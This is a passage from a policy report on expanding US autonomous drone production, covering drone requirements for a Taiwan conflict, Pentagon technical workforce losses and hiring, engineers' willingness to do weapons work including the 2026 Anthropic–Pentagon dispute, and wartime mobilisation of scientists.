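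Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. This argument works for a task like sorting parts, but works badly for certifying explosives or judging whether a weapon is safe to field, because few of the freed workers would be qualified.

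The broadest disagreement is about how long a working machine takes to become common. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years between a humanoid prototype that can do everything a person can and 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots. He compares this to Waymo, whose driverless cars work but will take years to replace most taxis. In Binder's model, there are hundreds of millions of robots about eight years after full automation. The two estimates are closer than they sound, because the participant counts from the prototype and Binder counts from the point when AI can already do all the work.

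None of this helps a government that wants drones within three years, unless AI that can run the factories arrives almost immediately. Binder writes that nobody knows whether it will come in 2030 or 2050.

### How many drones a war over Taiwan would take

Two think-tank studies give numbers, and they describe different wars. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), plan for Taiwan to stop a Chinese invasion at sea largely by itself. They suggest "tens of thousands of drones", spread over four zones:

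- From 80 to 40 km offshore, long-range drones in the air, on the surface and under water damage ships and use up their defensive missiles.
- From 40 to 5 km, mines slow the landing craft and one-way attack drones hit them.
- Over the last 5 km, short-range drones attack ships within sight of the shore.
- On the beaches, short-range drones attack the troops who get through.

The attack drones in the last two zones would have terminal guidance, according to Breaking Defense's *Taiwan should create drone swarm ‘asymmetric hellscape’ to blunt Chinese invasion* (2026). They would count as semi-autonomous if a person picked the target. The outer zones might need more autonomy, because a drone 60 km out would be much harder to control despite jamming. Pettyjohn and Campbell give no number for any level of autonomy.

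Tens of thousands of drones is far fewer than the millions that Ukraine uses each year. The difference makes some sense, because Ukraine's drones attack soldiers and vehicles along a very long front for years, while an invasion fleet offers fewer targets over a shorter time. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that China's navy could land only 19,000 troops in one trip.

The Stimson Center's *Strategic Sufficiency* (2025) estimates that American forces would need 2,100 to 6,500 small drones a day in a major war with China lasting 45 to 180 days, with 27.5 to 41% of them lost or disabled daily. A limited conflict of 14 to 30 days would require 400 to 1,275 a day. The drones are light enough for a soldier to carry. Nearly half are for reconnaissance, and about 15% are for strikes.

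The study gives daily rates, and the total depends on what happens to a drone after its first day. The low column below uses the smallest daily figures for 45 days, and the high column uses the largest for 180 days.

| What the total assumes | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Every drone lasts one day | 95,000 | 1.2 million |
| Forces replace only the drones they lose | 28,000 | 485,000 |
| Strike drones only, each used once | 13,500 | 180,000 |

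The estimates look more like rounded judgments than the output of a battle simulation. For a major war, the pessimistic requirement is exactly twice the optimistic one in every category. The study's daily loss rate for strike drones, 40 to 50%, would also be too low if most of them were one-way attack drones.

Even so, the totals are useful for judging scale. Ukraine made at least 4 million drones in 2025, a rate that would have met the highest total in under four months. The American companies in Drone Dominance were delivering about 140 a day in the summer of 2026. That is roughly a fifteenth of the lowest daily requirement for a major war, and less than half of the 300 strike drones included in that requirement. Other American programmes also buy drones, but the gap is clearly large.

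Those FPV drones would also be of limited use unless US troops were already on Taiwan or nearby islands. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that forces farther away would need longer-range drones, which cost more, so the US would have fewer of them. CNAS (2024) urged the Pentagon to buy "good enough" long-range drones in quantities that allow for heavy losses, but did not say how many.

Taiwan would have to build or buy most of its drones before a war, because factories under attack cannot be relied on to triple their output. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect an invasion to begin with attacks on Taiwan's satellites and digital networks, soon followed by thousands of air and missile strikes. Taiwan now makes only 8,000 to 10,000 drones a year, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security think tank. At 10,000 a year, it would have 30,000 after three years. If output grew each year as fast as Ukraine's did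 in 2024, it would have about 113,000, but Taiwan would have to achieve that growth without the cheap Chinese parts that Ukraine relied on. Some of the drones would also be useless against ships.

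## Audits of the defence technical workforce: numbers, pay and losses

Denain and Rivière's forecast assumes there will be enough competent engineers. The Pentagon cannot easily check whether it has enough, because it has not finished counting its AI specialists. It also lost about a tenth of its civilian staff in 2025, and the published figures don't show how many of them were engineers.

Auditors leave out suppliers' staff, so their findings mainly concern work a ministry must do itself, such as awarding contracts, overseeing tests and accepting deliveries.

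### The unfinished count of AI specialists

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Department of Defense could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. The department had described the main kinds of AI work and listed some of the occupations involved, such as computer scientist. But it had not marked the relevant posts in its personnel databases, put anyone in charge of finishing the identification process, or set a deadline for it.

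Job titles are a poor guide to how many people can do a particular kind of technical work, because one computer scientist may maintain payroll software while another trains a drone's software to recognise tanks. If a crash programme needed 300 people to test target recognition, officials with only job titles to go on would not know whether they already employed 100 or 1,000. They could not decide sensibly between hiring, retraining and transferring people from other work.

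GAO made three recommendations, and the Pentagon replied with a plan in August 2024.

| Recommendation | Status | The Pentagon's response |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility for identifying the AI workforce | Open | Finish by the end of March 2027 |
| Set a timetable for the remaining steps | Open | Mark AI roles in the databases by September 2026, with extra funding |
| Align the personnel plan with the department's strategy | Partially addressed | A new plan, which still uses inconsistent terms for AI staff |

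GAO last updated its notes on all three in September 2025, when the Pentagon had sent nothing further. There seems to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon met the September 2026 date. *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent*, a 2026 article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reported that the department still had no comprehensive data on which AI specialists were leaving or why. Even if the count is now complete, it came a year too late to record who left in 2025.

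### The loss of 78,000 civilian employees

The Pentagon had 793,155 civilian employees at the start of 2025 and 714,780 a year later, according to GAO's May audit, *Civilian Workforce* (2026). The 9.9% fall was larger than the 5 to 8% the department had planned. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) puts the fall at 10.7%, mainly because it excludes people on unpaid leave.

The best-known cause was deferred resignation, which let employees stop work, stay on the payroll for months and then leave. About 70,000 people applied, officials approved about 53,200, and 46,229 people had left under the scheme by the end of December. The Pentagon also froze most hiring. It took on 33,781 civilians in 2025, about 59,500 fewer than in an average year.

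The hiring freeze appears to have reduced staff numbers more than the extra departures did. GAO found that departures were about 14,400 below average from January to August and 33,800 above average from September to December. About 19,300 more people left over the whole year than usual, so reduced hiring accounts for roughly three-quarters of the fall in staff numbers. Many of those who took deferred resignation would probably have left anyway, and some seem to have delayed leaving to get the offer.

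The monthly headcount also recorded many departures months after people had stopped working. More than half of the year's fall came in September, when most deferred resignations took effect. But DefenseScoop's *Watchdog review sheds new light on DOGE’s downsizing impacts at DOD* reports that people who took the offer usually spent five to nine months on paid leave first, so their offices had lost most of them by the spring or early summer. At seven months each, 46,000 people add up to about 27,000 person-years of paid leave.

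Rehiring will be harder where managers also abolished posts. Officials in several organisations, including the Navy and Air Force departments, told GAO that they had to eliminate one position for every application to the first deferred resignation scheme, even if they refused the application.

The effects on the department's work are unclear. GAO interviewed officials from 12 organisations between June and September 2025. Eight reported measurable benefits, and nine reported problems, including strained capacity and lost knowledge. These were early impressions, and the Pentagon had no plan to study the effects. It agreed to GAO's recommendation to make one, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

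The Pentagon still bought drones unusually quickly after the cuts. It ran the first round of Drone Dominance in 2026, when most of the departing staff had already left, and the delays seem to have come mainly from a shortage of parts. But that round was worth only about $112 million. In a crash programme, the smaller staff would have to write far more contracts and inspect far more drones.

### How many of the leavers were technical

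*Pentagon launches 'War Force' campaign in push for software engineers* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the department lost 24,366 "technical" employees by the end of the 2025 budget year and another 2,787 in the following quarter. Dawn Locke, who led GAO's review, told DefenseScoop that this category includes computer operators, dental assistants and data entry specialists, whose jobs need training below degree level, so the figures do not measure losses of engineers.

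Engineers and computer scientists are in the "professional" group, along with doctors, lawyers and teachers. Most of the government's IT specialists count as "administrative". The table gives the main groups from GAO's figures for the second half of 2025, and the total also includes smaller groups.

| Group | Left, July to early October | Left, October to early January | Hired, both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
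| Professional | 6,092 | 5,006 | 3,209 |
| Administrative | 15,543 | 10,314 | 3,732 |
| Technical | 24,366 | 2,787 | 2,833 |
| Blue-collar | at most about 1,400 | 3,404 | 2,231 |
| Total | 55,861 | 23,178 | 13,996 |

About 11,100 people in the professional group left in those six months or so. The number of engineers and scientists who left must be lower, because the group includes many other occupations. About 3.5 professionals left for each one the department hired. At that rate of hiring, replacing the net loss of 7,900 would have taken about 16 months, even if nobody else had left.

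The technical figures look unreliable. Technical departures fell by almost 90% between the two periods, while blue-collar departures at least doubled, even though far fewer people left overall. Most likely, the Pentagon classed many blue-collar workers as technical in the first period. If so, the 24,366 may include thousands of the mechanics and electronics workers that a drone force needs, but hardly any of the software engineers that readers would expect from the headline number.

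Counts by occupation are more useful. Terrill cites a report that the Pentagon lost about 7,600 IT workers. Across the federal government, 19,519 technology employees left in 2025, for a net loss of 17,228, according to Defense One's *After pushing thousands of federal tech workers to leave last year* (2026). Only about 450 of those who left were laid off, but many former employees dispute that they left voluntarily and told reporters they had faced toxic workplaces or threats of dismissal.

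Nobody seems to have counted how many of these people went to work for defence suppliers. An engineer who moves from a Navy laboratory to a drone company is still part of the technical workforce and may be more useful there, but the ministry has lost someone who could judge whether the company's drone works.

### The Defense Digital Service and other small units

Department-wide totals can hide losses in small offices. The Defense Digital Service had 14 people, who built software for urgent problems, including tools for military aid to Ukraine and for detecting drones. In April 2025 the whole team, including its director, was leaving, 11 of them through deferred resignation, according to WLS-AM's *Pentagon’s Defense Digital Service team resigns en masse* (2025). TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning* reports that staff blamed pressure from the Department of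 Government Efficiency, the White House's cost-cutting team.

The Pentagon gave the unit's work to its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, but the office did not get the people who had been doing it. GAO wants the same office to organise the count of AI specialists.

Those 14 people were less than 0.02% of the department's net loss. Other offices that matter to autonomous weapons are nearly as small. The Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges and facilities, had 23 civilian employees in September 2025, according to GAO. Losing five of them would barely change the department's total but could disrupt test planning for several weapons at once.

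Axios' *Bonfire of expertise* (2025) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit also lost its director, Doug Beck, who resigned abruptly in August 2025. The unit was running the Replicator programme, whose deadline fell that month.

### From vacancy to first day at work

A federal agency must normally get approval for a post, advertise it, check applicants' qualifications, hold interviews and make an offer. The successful candidate then needs a background check and, for many defence jobs, a security clearance. Each step may be reasonable, but together they keep candidates waiting, including those who have other offers.

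The best public evidence on how long hiring takes comes from Tech Force, a government-wide scheme launched in late 2025 to hire 1,000 technologists for temporary posts. It should hire more quickly than average because it has White House backing and uses a faster hiring route. FedScoop (2026) reported on its progress in May, and FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) gives the latest count.

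| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Launch, with a goal of 1,000 people |
| Early February 2026 | 6,000 applications |
| Late May 2026 | About 200 hired, about 10 of them at work |
| Mid-November 2026 | About 500 at work |

In May only one in 20 of the people hired through Tech Force had started work. By November the scheme was bringing people in much faster, but it had taken nearly a year to reach 500, half its goal. Robles (2026), in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*, reports that the 500 are spread across various agencies, and it isn't clear how many work for the Pentagon.

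Security clearance can add months to hiring. OPM's *Mission Engineer*, a Pentagon vacancy open until 22 December 2026, involves simulating weapons in combat and assessing how well they would work. The job requires a top-secret clearance with access to specially restricted intelligence. For this clearance, investigators check a candidate's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct.

The post lasts two years and can be extended to four. If an engineer spent the first six months waiting for access to classified work, the Pentagon would lose a quarter of a two-year term. A crash programme could move its candidates to the front of the queue, though other programmes would then wait longer. It could also keep more of its software unclassified. This seems feasible for some of the work, since companies already sell target-recognition modules on the open market.

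The Pentagon received more than 15,000 applications for cyber apprenticeships and closed the competition early (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). Some technologists refuse to work on weapons, but the department evidently has more candidates than places at this junior level. Application counts don't show how many experienced engineers, who could lead a team from the first month, would join.

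### Federal pay and private offers

The pay gap is widest for new graduates. ARI compares a typical federal starting salary with a private offer to an invented graduate, Maya, who takes the private job after waiting more than five weeks for the Pentagon to reply. The other two salaries come from recent Pentagon vacancies.

| Job | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Federal data scientist, entry level | $55,000 |
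| Pentagon software engineer, War Force scheme | from $125,776 |
| Pentagon Mission Engineer, Washington | $143,913 to $187,093 |
| Entry-level AI job at a mid-tier technology firm | $145,000 plus shares and a signing bonus |

The private firm in ARI's example pays a new graduate slightly more than the Pentagon's minimum for a senior engineer in Washington. ARI is campaigning for reform and chose the example, so it does not measure the average gap. But ARI also cites RAND interviews with private-sector recruiters, one of whom said their company paid software engineers more than the legal pay limit for top civil servants.

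The government has several ways around its ordinary hiring and pay rules. The Mission Engineer post uses Schedule A(r), which exempts fellowships and similar temporary posts from the usual competitive procedure. The Pentagon can also offer bonuses and help with moving costs. Its January 2026 AI strategy directed the armed services to use special hiring and pay powers, but there seems to be no public count of how often they do so. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether the powers are too weak or managers aren't using them.

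A crash programme could pay engineers more without spending much by military standards. Giving 1,000 of them an extra $150,000 a year would cost $150 million, less than 1% of the $16.9 billion the Pentagon wanted for buying unmanned systems in 2027. It would be harder to get permission from Congress to exceed the legal limits on pay, and to explain the higher salaries to colleagues who do similar work for less.

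### Depot mechanics and electronics workers

Depots need skilled manual workers to repair aircraft, electronics and weapons. GAO's *Defense Workforce* (2025) found that the Pentagon had long struggled to recruit and keep them, and that a congressional limit on their pay may have contributed. Outdated job standards and wage surveys that didn't match local jobs also held pay down.

GAO examined these problems at several sites, including the Tobyhanna depot in Pennsylvania, where the Army opened its drone motor line in June 2026. The Army can install the machines for such a line in months, but it needs experienced technicians to keep them running and to find out why a batch of motors failed.

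The Pentagon made the problem worse in March 2025, when Hegseth disbanded its wage committee. By September, more than 60,000 manual workers in 87 areas still hadn't received that year's pay adjustment, according to Huron Insider's *GAO says that Edwards AFB and other installations are having trouble staffing*. The department later issued new pay tables for about 140,000 workers, as Lopez reports in *War Department ensures valuable Federal Wage System employees earn prevailing wages*.

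Depots have used faster hiring, special wage rates and bonuses to attract workers. How well these work everywhere is hard to judge because Edwards Air Force Base, which has about 1,500 such workers, had no measurable staffing targets. Higher pay at a depot can also draw mechanics away from the suppliers that make its parts, which helps the depot without adding anyone to the technical workforce.

Suppliers face a similar problem when production of a weapon stops for years, as it did with the Stinger missile. A factory can train beginners to assemble a finished design, as Russia's Alabuga plant did, but beginners still need someone to set up the line and correct their mistakes.

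### Short-term schemes and reserve commissions

In mid-2026 the Pentagon launched War Force, its own branch of Tech Force, to recruit hundreds of software engineers for terms of up to two years. Applications closed on 17 July, and the department planned interviews for later that month and August. No separate count of War Force hires seems to be public.

Tech Force is larger than earlier schemes. LawAI's *US Tech Force* reports that the previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year and the US Digital Corps had only 70 fellows in its 2024 group. But 500 new engineers replace only about 3% of the government's net loss of technology staff in 2025.

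Short terms bring in recent experience from industry and appeal to people who don't want a government career, but they also create constant turnover. A scheme with 1,000 people on two-year terms has to hire 500 every year to stay the same size, and testers may leave before a weapon they worked on reaches its final review.

The Army's Detachment 201 is a smaller experiment that commissions senior technology executives as part-time reserve officers to advise on particular projects. ARI considers it too small to solve the wider shortage. A few executives could greatly help the Army choose which software to buy, but they would not have time to test it.

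The Air Force's data and AI office describes a broader plan, approved in April 2026, in *Air Force Building Up AI Workforce* (2026). The service intends to speed up hiring, offer financial incentives and match recruits to important projects. It also wants to let AI specialists advance without becoming managers, and to make people prove their skills instead of just completing courses. These are sensible responses to the problems auditors and recruiters describe, but the announcement includes no hiring target, budget or results.

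### New military careers in autonomy

Uniformed specialists need a career path as well as training. If the personnel system has no category for drone technicians, the military may move them to unrelated jobs after one posting, or promote colleagues who followed a more traditional path. ARI cites a 2021 study with anecdotal evidence that people in the Navy who spent time on AI instead of traditional roles became "unpromotable".

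The Navy created a robotics warfare specialty for enlisted sailors in 2024, but only people from seven existing specialties could transfer into it. The Army has created an AI and machine-learning specialty, 49B, for officers. Vincent reports that in September 2026 Hegseth said every military department was phasing in new job categories for autonomy. He wanted these categories to provide "institutional knowledge and career paths".

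The new job categories should help commanders find and keep people who can already do the work. They won't produce new specialists until the services have written courses, found instructors and selected students, so they are likely to matter much more in a three-year programme than in a three-month emergency. There seem to be no public figures for the number of people who will fill the new jobs.

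Ukraine, which has far more experience of drone warfare than the US, has solved part of the problem by letting units buy drones directly from the companies whose engineers adapt them. This reduces a central ministry's work but moves the shortage of technical staff to suppliers. One large defence company in Kyiv has more unfilled technical jobs than Tech Force has engineers.

### Whether AI can make up for missing engineers

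On average, the Pentagon would need only a small productivity gain from AI to offset its losses. If a tenth of the staff leave, the rest can do the same work by becoming 11% more productive (1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11). Many programmers could probably achieve this easily, because current AI models can write and correct large amounts of code. Mechanics would find it harder, and a productivity gain can't help an office whose whole staff has left.

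The total gain depends on how much of a job AI can speed up. If AI makes a share p of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the team's output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ k)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Three times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 |

Suppose programming and simulation take up 60% of a drone software team's time, and flight tests, meetings and official reviews take up the rest. If AI made the programming and simulation ten times faster, the team's output would slightly more than double. Even if AI made them instant, output would only rise to 2.5 times its original level. To gain more, the Pentagon would have to shorten the tests and reviews too.

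There is little public evidence of how much AI has helped the Pentagon's own engineers. ARI reports that the department has created over 100,000 AI agents, but that count doesn't show how much work they do. The Defense Logistics Agency told GAO that automating its personnel work had cut manual tasks by 30%, but this figure is self-reported and concerns paperwork, not weapons engineering.

Pentagon leaders want technology to fill some of the workforce gaps. In *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says* (Graham, 2026), the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, argues for using its skilled people "in a much more effective way". A ministry can also give existing staff a new AI tool within weeks, whereas Tech Force needed nearly a year to bring in 500 people.

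Experienced staff are still needed to notice when AI-written software passes its tests but would fail in combat, and government officials have to take responsibility for accepting a weapon. AI should therefore help most with the shortage of programmers, whom War Force was set up to recruit, and do much less to replace test engineers, inspectors and depot mechanics.

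## Surveys and disputes: whether technologists will work on weapons

Higher pay and faster hiring help only if engineers are willing to build weapons. In surveys from 2020 and 2021, most American technologists accepted some kinds of military work, but a large majority disliked the idea of AI that kills without supervision. Those surveys came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Since then, the actions of companies and their staff have provided better evidence, especially in the 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon.

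### The CSET survey of AI professionals

In spring 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills in six American metropolitan areas. Only 160 replied. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that 38% felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Department of Defense, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative, including 7% who felt extremely negative.

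Willingness varied much more from project to project. Each person also read about one of five hypothetical contracts and said how willing they would be to work on it. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief, 86% were willing, compared with 42% of those who read about augmented-reality headsets that would make American soldiers more effective in battle.

These groups were very small. The 42% represents 8 of 19 people, so given sampling error, the true share could be anywhere from about 23% to 64%. Fewer people might also agree to work on a drone that picks its own targets than on a headset, which isn't a weapon.

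Some of the reluctance probably had little to do with killing. People were also less willing to work on the department's back-office software than on disaster relief, perhaps because the work sounded dull or they distrusted the department. The most common response to the battlefield projects was to avoid working on them, and resignation and public protest were among the least common. A manager can usually replace an engineer who quietly moves to another team, but a public campaign can lose the company its contract.

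A foreign threat seemed to motivate mainly people who already liked the idea of defence work. Of those who felt positive about it, 40% said that a greater threat to the United States would make them more willing, compared with 9% (3 of 33) of those who felt negative. But they answered in peacetime, and a real attack might change more minds than a survey question does.

The low response rate is the survey's biggest weakness. Aiken and colleagues removed any mention of defence from some invitations and saw no clear change in the number of replies, which suggests that the subject did not deter people from replying. The people who replied could still have had unusual opinions.

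### RAND's questions about lethal force

RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the US military, ran a larger survey between December 2020 and April 2021, according to ExecutiveGov. It covered engineers at large Silicon Valley companies and at defence contractors, as well as graduates of leading computer science departments. CSET, which later compared the two surveys, reports 1,178 replies and a response rate of only 1.1%.

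RAND told people in the invitation that the Department of Defense was paying for the study and would have access to the responses. It promised not to reveal names, but some critics of the military may have declined to take part anyway. Others may have been keen to give the Pentagon their opinion, so it is hard to say which way this biased the results.

The survey asked people how comfortable they were with different ways the US military might use AI. The scenarios differed in how far the AI was from the battlefield, how much destruction it caused and how closely a person supervised it, according to *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, a repost of RAND's summary by UNDEF, an Argentine defence university. About a third of respondents from three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses.

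| Project or use of AI | Survey | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather for US disaster relief | CSET, 21 people | 86% willing to work on it |
| The same work with US allies | CSET, 26 people | 81% willing to work on it |
| Headsets for US soldiers in battle | CSET, 19 people | 42% willing to work on it |
| Managing battlefield supply chains | RAND | "overwhelmingly comfortable" |
| Lethal force without supervision | RAND | 71% uncomfortable |

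The engineers in RAND's survey accepted AI that moves supplies to the battlefield, so they had no general objection to helping an army fight. They objected much more to AI that itself decides to kill someone.

But CSET points out that being comfortable with a use of AI is different from being willing to build it. An engineer might approve of armed drones but prefer to work on games, or dislike them but take the job for the salary. The 71% also doesn't apply to autonomous weapons that an operator watches and can stop, which RAND's respondents may well have found more acceptable than weapons with no supervision.

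Academic researchers seem to have had similar views. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, found overwhelming opposition to researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but less opposition to work on military logistics.

### Interviews and polls since 2025

There seems to be no newer survey of technologists on this scale, so it is unclear how the war in Ukraine has changed their answers. The closest recent evidence comes from interviews with commercial AI firms in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025). None of the interviewees called the ethics of military AI an absolute "deal breaker" for their firm. Most would accept a contract that could have lethal effects, but several start-ups would not, even if a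 person controlled the system. One interviewee would probably refuse to build anything "of a uniquely military capability".

These interviews show which contracts firms might sign, which matters because one contract can bring in hundreds of engineers at once. They provide little evidence of how many of those engineers would then ask for a transfer.

Polls of the general public are more recent but less relevant, because hardly any respondents could write targeting software. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 US adults taken on 25 February 2026, at the height of the Anthropic dispute. It found that 49% supported researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them, and only 21% supported deploying them. Public opinion might still affect what Congress funds.

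### Google and Project Maven

The best-known case of technologists refusing military work began in 2017, when the Pentagon launched Project Maven to develop software that could detect and classify objects in images. Google won an 18-month contract. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build warfare technology. Several employees resigned.

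The staff got most of what they wanted. Aiken and colleagues recount that Google let the contract run out and said it would "not support the use of AI for weaponized systems". But Google did not give up all military work.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reports that the break set back the Pentagon's work on military AI, but does not give the length of the delay. Maven continued, and the data company Palantir now runs the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence.

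Microsoft employees had less success the same year when they asked the company to drop its bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. Microsoft kept its bid and won the contract in October 2019. A protest can evidently stop a project when the company's leaders are willing to give way, and Google's leaders may have found that easier because Maven was a small part of the company's business.

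In February 2025, less than seven years after promising not to build AI for weapons, Google removed that commitment from its published principles. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract records that show Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI working closely with the military.

### Anthropic's two limits on military use

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was not refusing to work with the military. It signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and had loosened its terms for national security customers. But it still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes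 the main events from a later court opinion:

- In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts.
- On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept such terms.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk".
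- On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon and Anthropic mainly disagreed over who decides how the military uses software it has bought. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, while Anthropic wanted to keep its two limits even on lawful uses. In September a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, two to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude so that it would not perform authorised tasks.

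A federal judge in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was illegal because it punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon. On 13 October the company asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the appeals ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. The court seems not to have decided by early December.

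### How long it took to replace Claude

This dispute gives a rough measure of how long it takes to replace a supplier that refuses, which the surveys cannot provide. The Pentagon meant to finish the replacement by the end of August. On 11 September it was still moving its classified work to other models and expected to be done by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The BBC reported on 5 October that the military had stopped using Claude. The Korean news site iNews24, which summarises that report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, including Maven, and says the Pentagon had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

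Replacing Claude therefore took about seven months from the order to remove it. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the change had "no operational impact" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar had an interest in saying so, because Palantir runs Maven. Even if he is right, engineers spent part of those seven months moving old work to new models instead of building something else. Nobody seems to have published how many people that took.

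The ban on Claude probably had little effect on autonomous weapons. The military used Claude mainly for research and intelligence analysis, and a small drone's target recognition runs on much simpler software. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, thought no current language model should be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, according to Bloomberg Government. The ban also stops defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work, so some drone companies may have lost a programming tool. They can buy similar ones from OpenAI or Google.

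Seven months was enough only because other suppliers were ready to step in. The Pentagon would have been much worse off if all the leading companies had refused together.

The pressure on Anthropic will probably make companies that already depend on military contracts more careful about refusing. A start-up with plenty of civilian customers might instead decide that selling to the Pentagon is not worth the risk. The record so far fits the first prediction better, though it covers only a few very large companies and less than a year.

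### Letters from staff at other AI companies

Many employees of Anthropic's competitors sided with it. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 100 Google workers wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, on the day Anthropic refused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that OpenAI would push for the same two limits in its own negotiations.

An open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged Google and OpenAI to resist the Pentagon's pressure. By the following Monday, 691 Google and 96 OpenAI employees had signed it, according to *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI* in The New American, a conservative magazine. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the total later approached a thousand.

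Fewer than one in 200 of Google's employees signed in those first days. Many of the rest probably never saw the letter or didn't want their employer to see their name on it, so they didn't necessarily disagree. Signing is also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. The letter was more moderate than the one in 2018 because it asked for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than an end to the companies' military work.

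The Pentagon now uses models from both companies, among others, in place of Claude. If the letter delayed their military work, the delay was too short to stop them from taking over within months. The letter might have had more effect if most signers were senior researchers whom the companies could not do without, but the published totals do not show who signed.

### Engineers who want defence work

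Many people want these jobs. The drone maker Anduril, founded in 2017 to build military technology, had several thousand employees by 2025. Thousands of new firms have entered the American defence market. Tech Force and the Pentagon's cyber apprenticeships both drew far more applicants than they had places for.

These numbers show that employers can find applicants, but they are a poor measure of willingness to build autonomous weapons. Anduril's staff includes factory workers and salespeople, and a new defence firm may make batteries rather than weapons. Many Tech Force applicants presumably wanted to fix civilian agencies' software. The totals also leave out people who never considered applying.

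Defence companies seem to recruit from a different group of people than Silicon Valley companies do. In RAND's survey, almost 20% of the software engineers at defence contractors had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2% of those in Silicon Valley, according to ExecutiveGov. Yet nearly 90% of all respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against foreign aggression, so many more of them might take up defence work if they saw such a war coming.

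An invasion can greatly change engineers' willingness to work on weapons, as it did in Ukraine. Many of the engineers who joined the country's hundreds of new drone companies had worked on civilian software and electronics. Patriotism was surely a large part of their motivation, but some civilian work had disappeared, and a defence job could protect an engineer from the draft. Many others left the country. American engineers far from the fighting might respond less strongly, even to a war over Taiwan.

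For most technical jobs, reluctance would slow recruiting but not prevent it. Suppose a programme needs 300 software engineers, and one in 20 of the willing engineers it approaches takes the job. It must then reach 6,000 willing engineers. If 86% of engineers are willing, as in CSET's disaster-relief project, recruiters have to approach about 7,000. If everyone who was uncomfortable in RAND's survey refused, only 29% would be willing, and recruiters would have to approach about 20,700. That is about three times as many, but still a small share of the well over a million software developers in the United States.

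The same refusal rate would hurt a programme much more if very few people had the experience it needed. If only 50 engineers in the country had got target recognition working on a jammed battlefield, and 71% of them refused, the programme would have about 15 candidates. Some of those would already work for other weapons makers, so hiring them would slow another programme.

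## How states mobilised scientists in wartime

In the autumn of 1940 nobody in the United States had built a practical microwave radar. The government gathered about 30 physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), few of whom had worked on radar, and they had a crude set working on a roof about ten weeks after the government approved the contract. A state at war can evidently overcome a shortage of people with the right experience. Getting that radar to the forces took much longer, however, and other American scientists were meanwhile in uniform doing jobs unrelated to science.

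### How the OSRD worked

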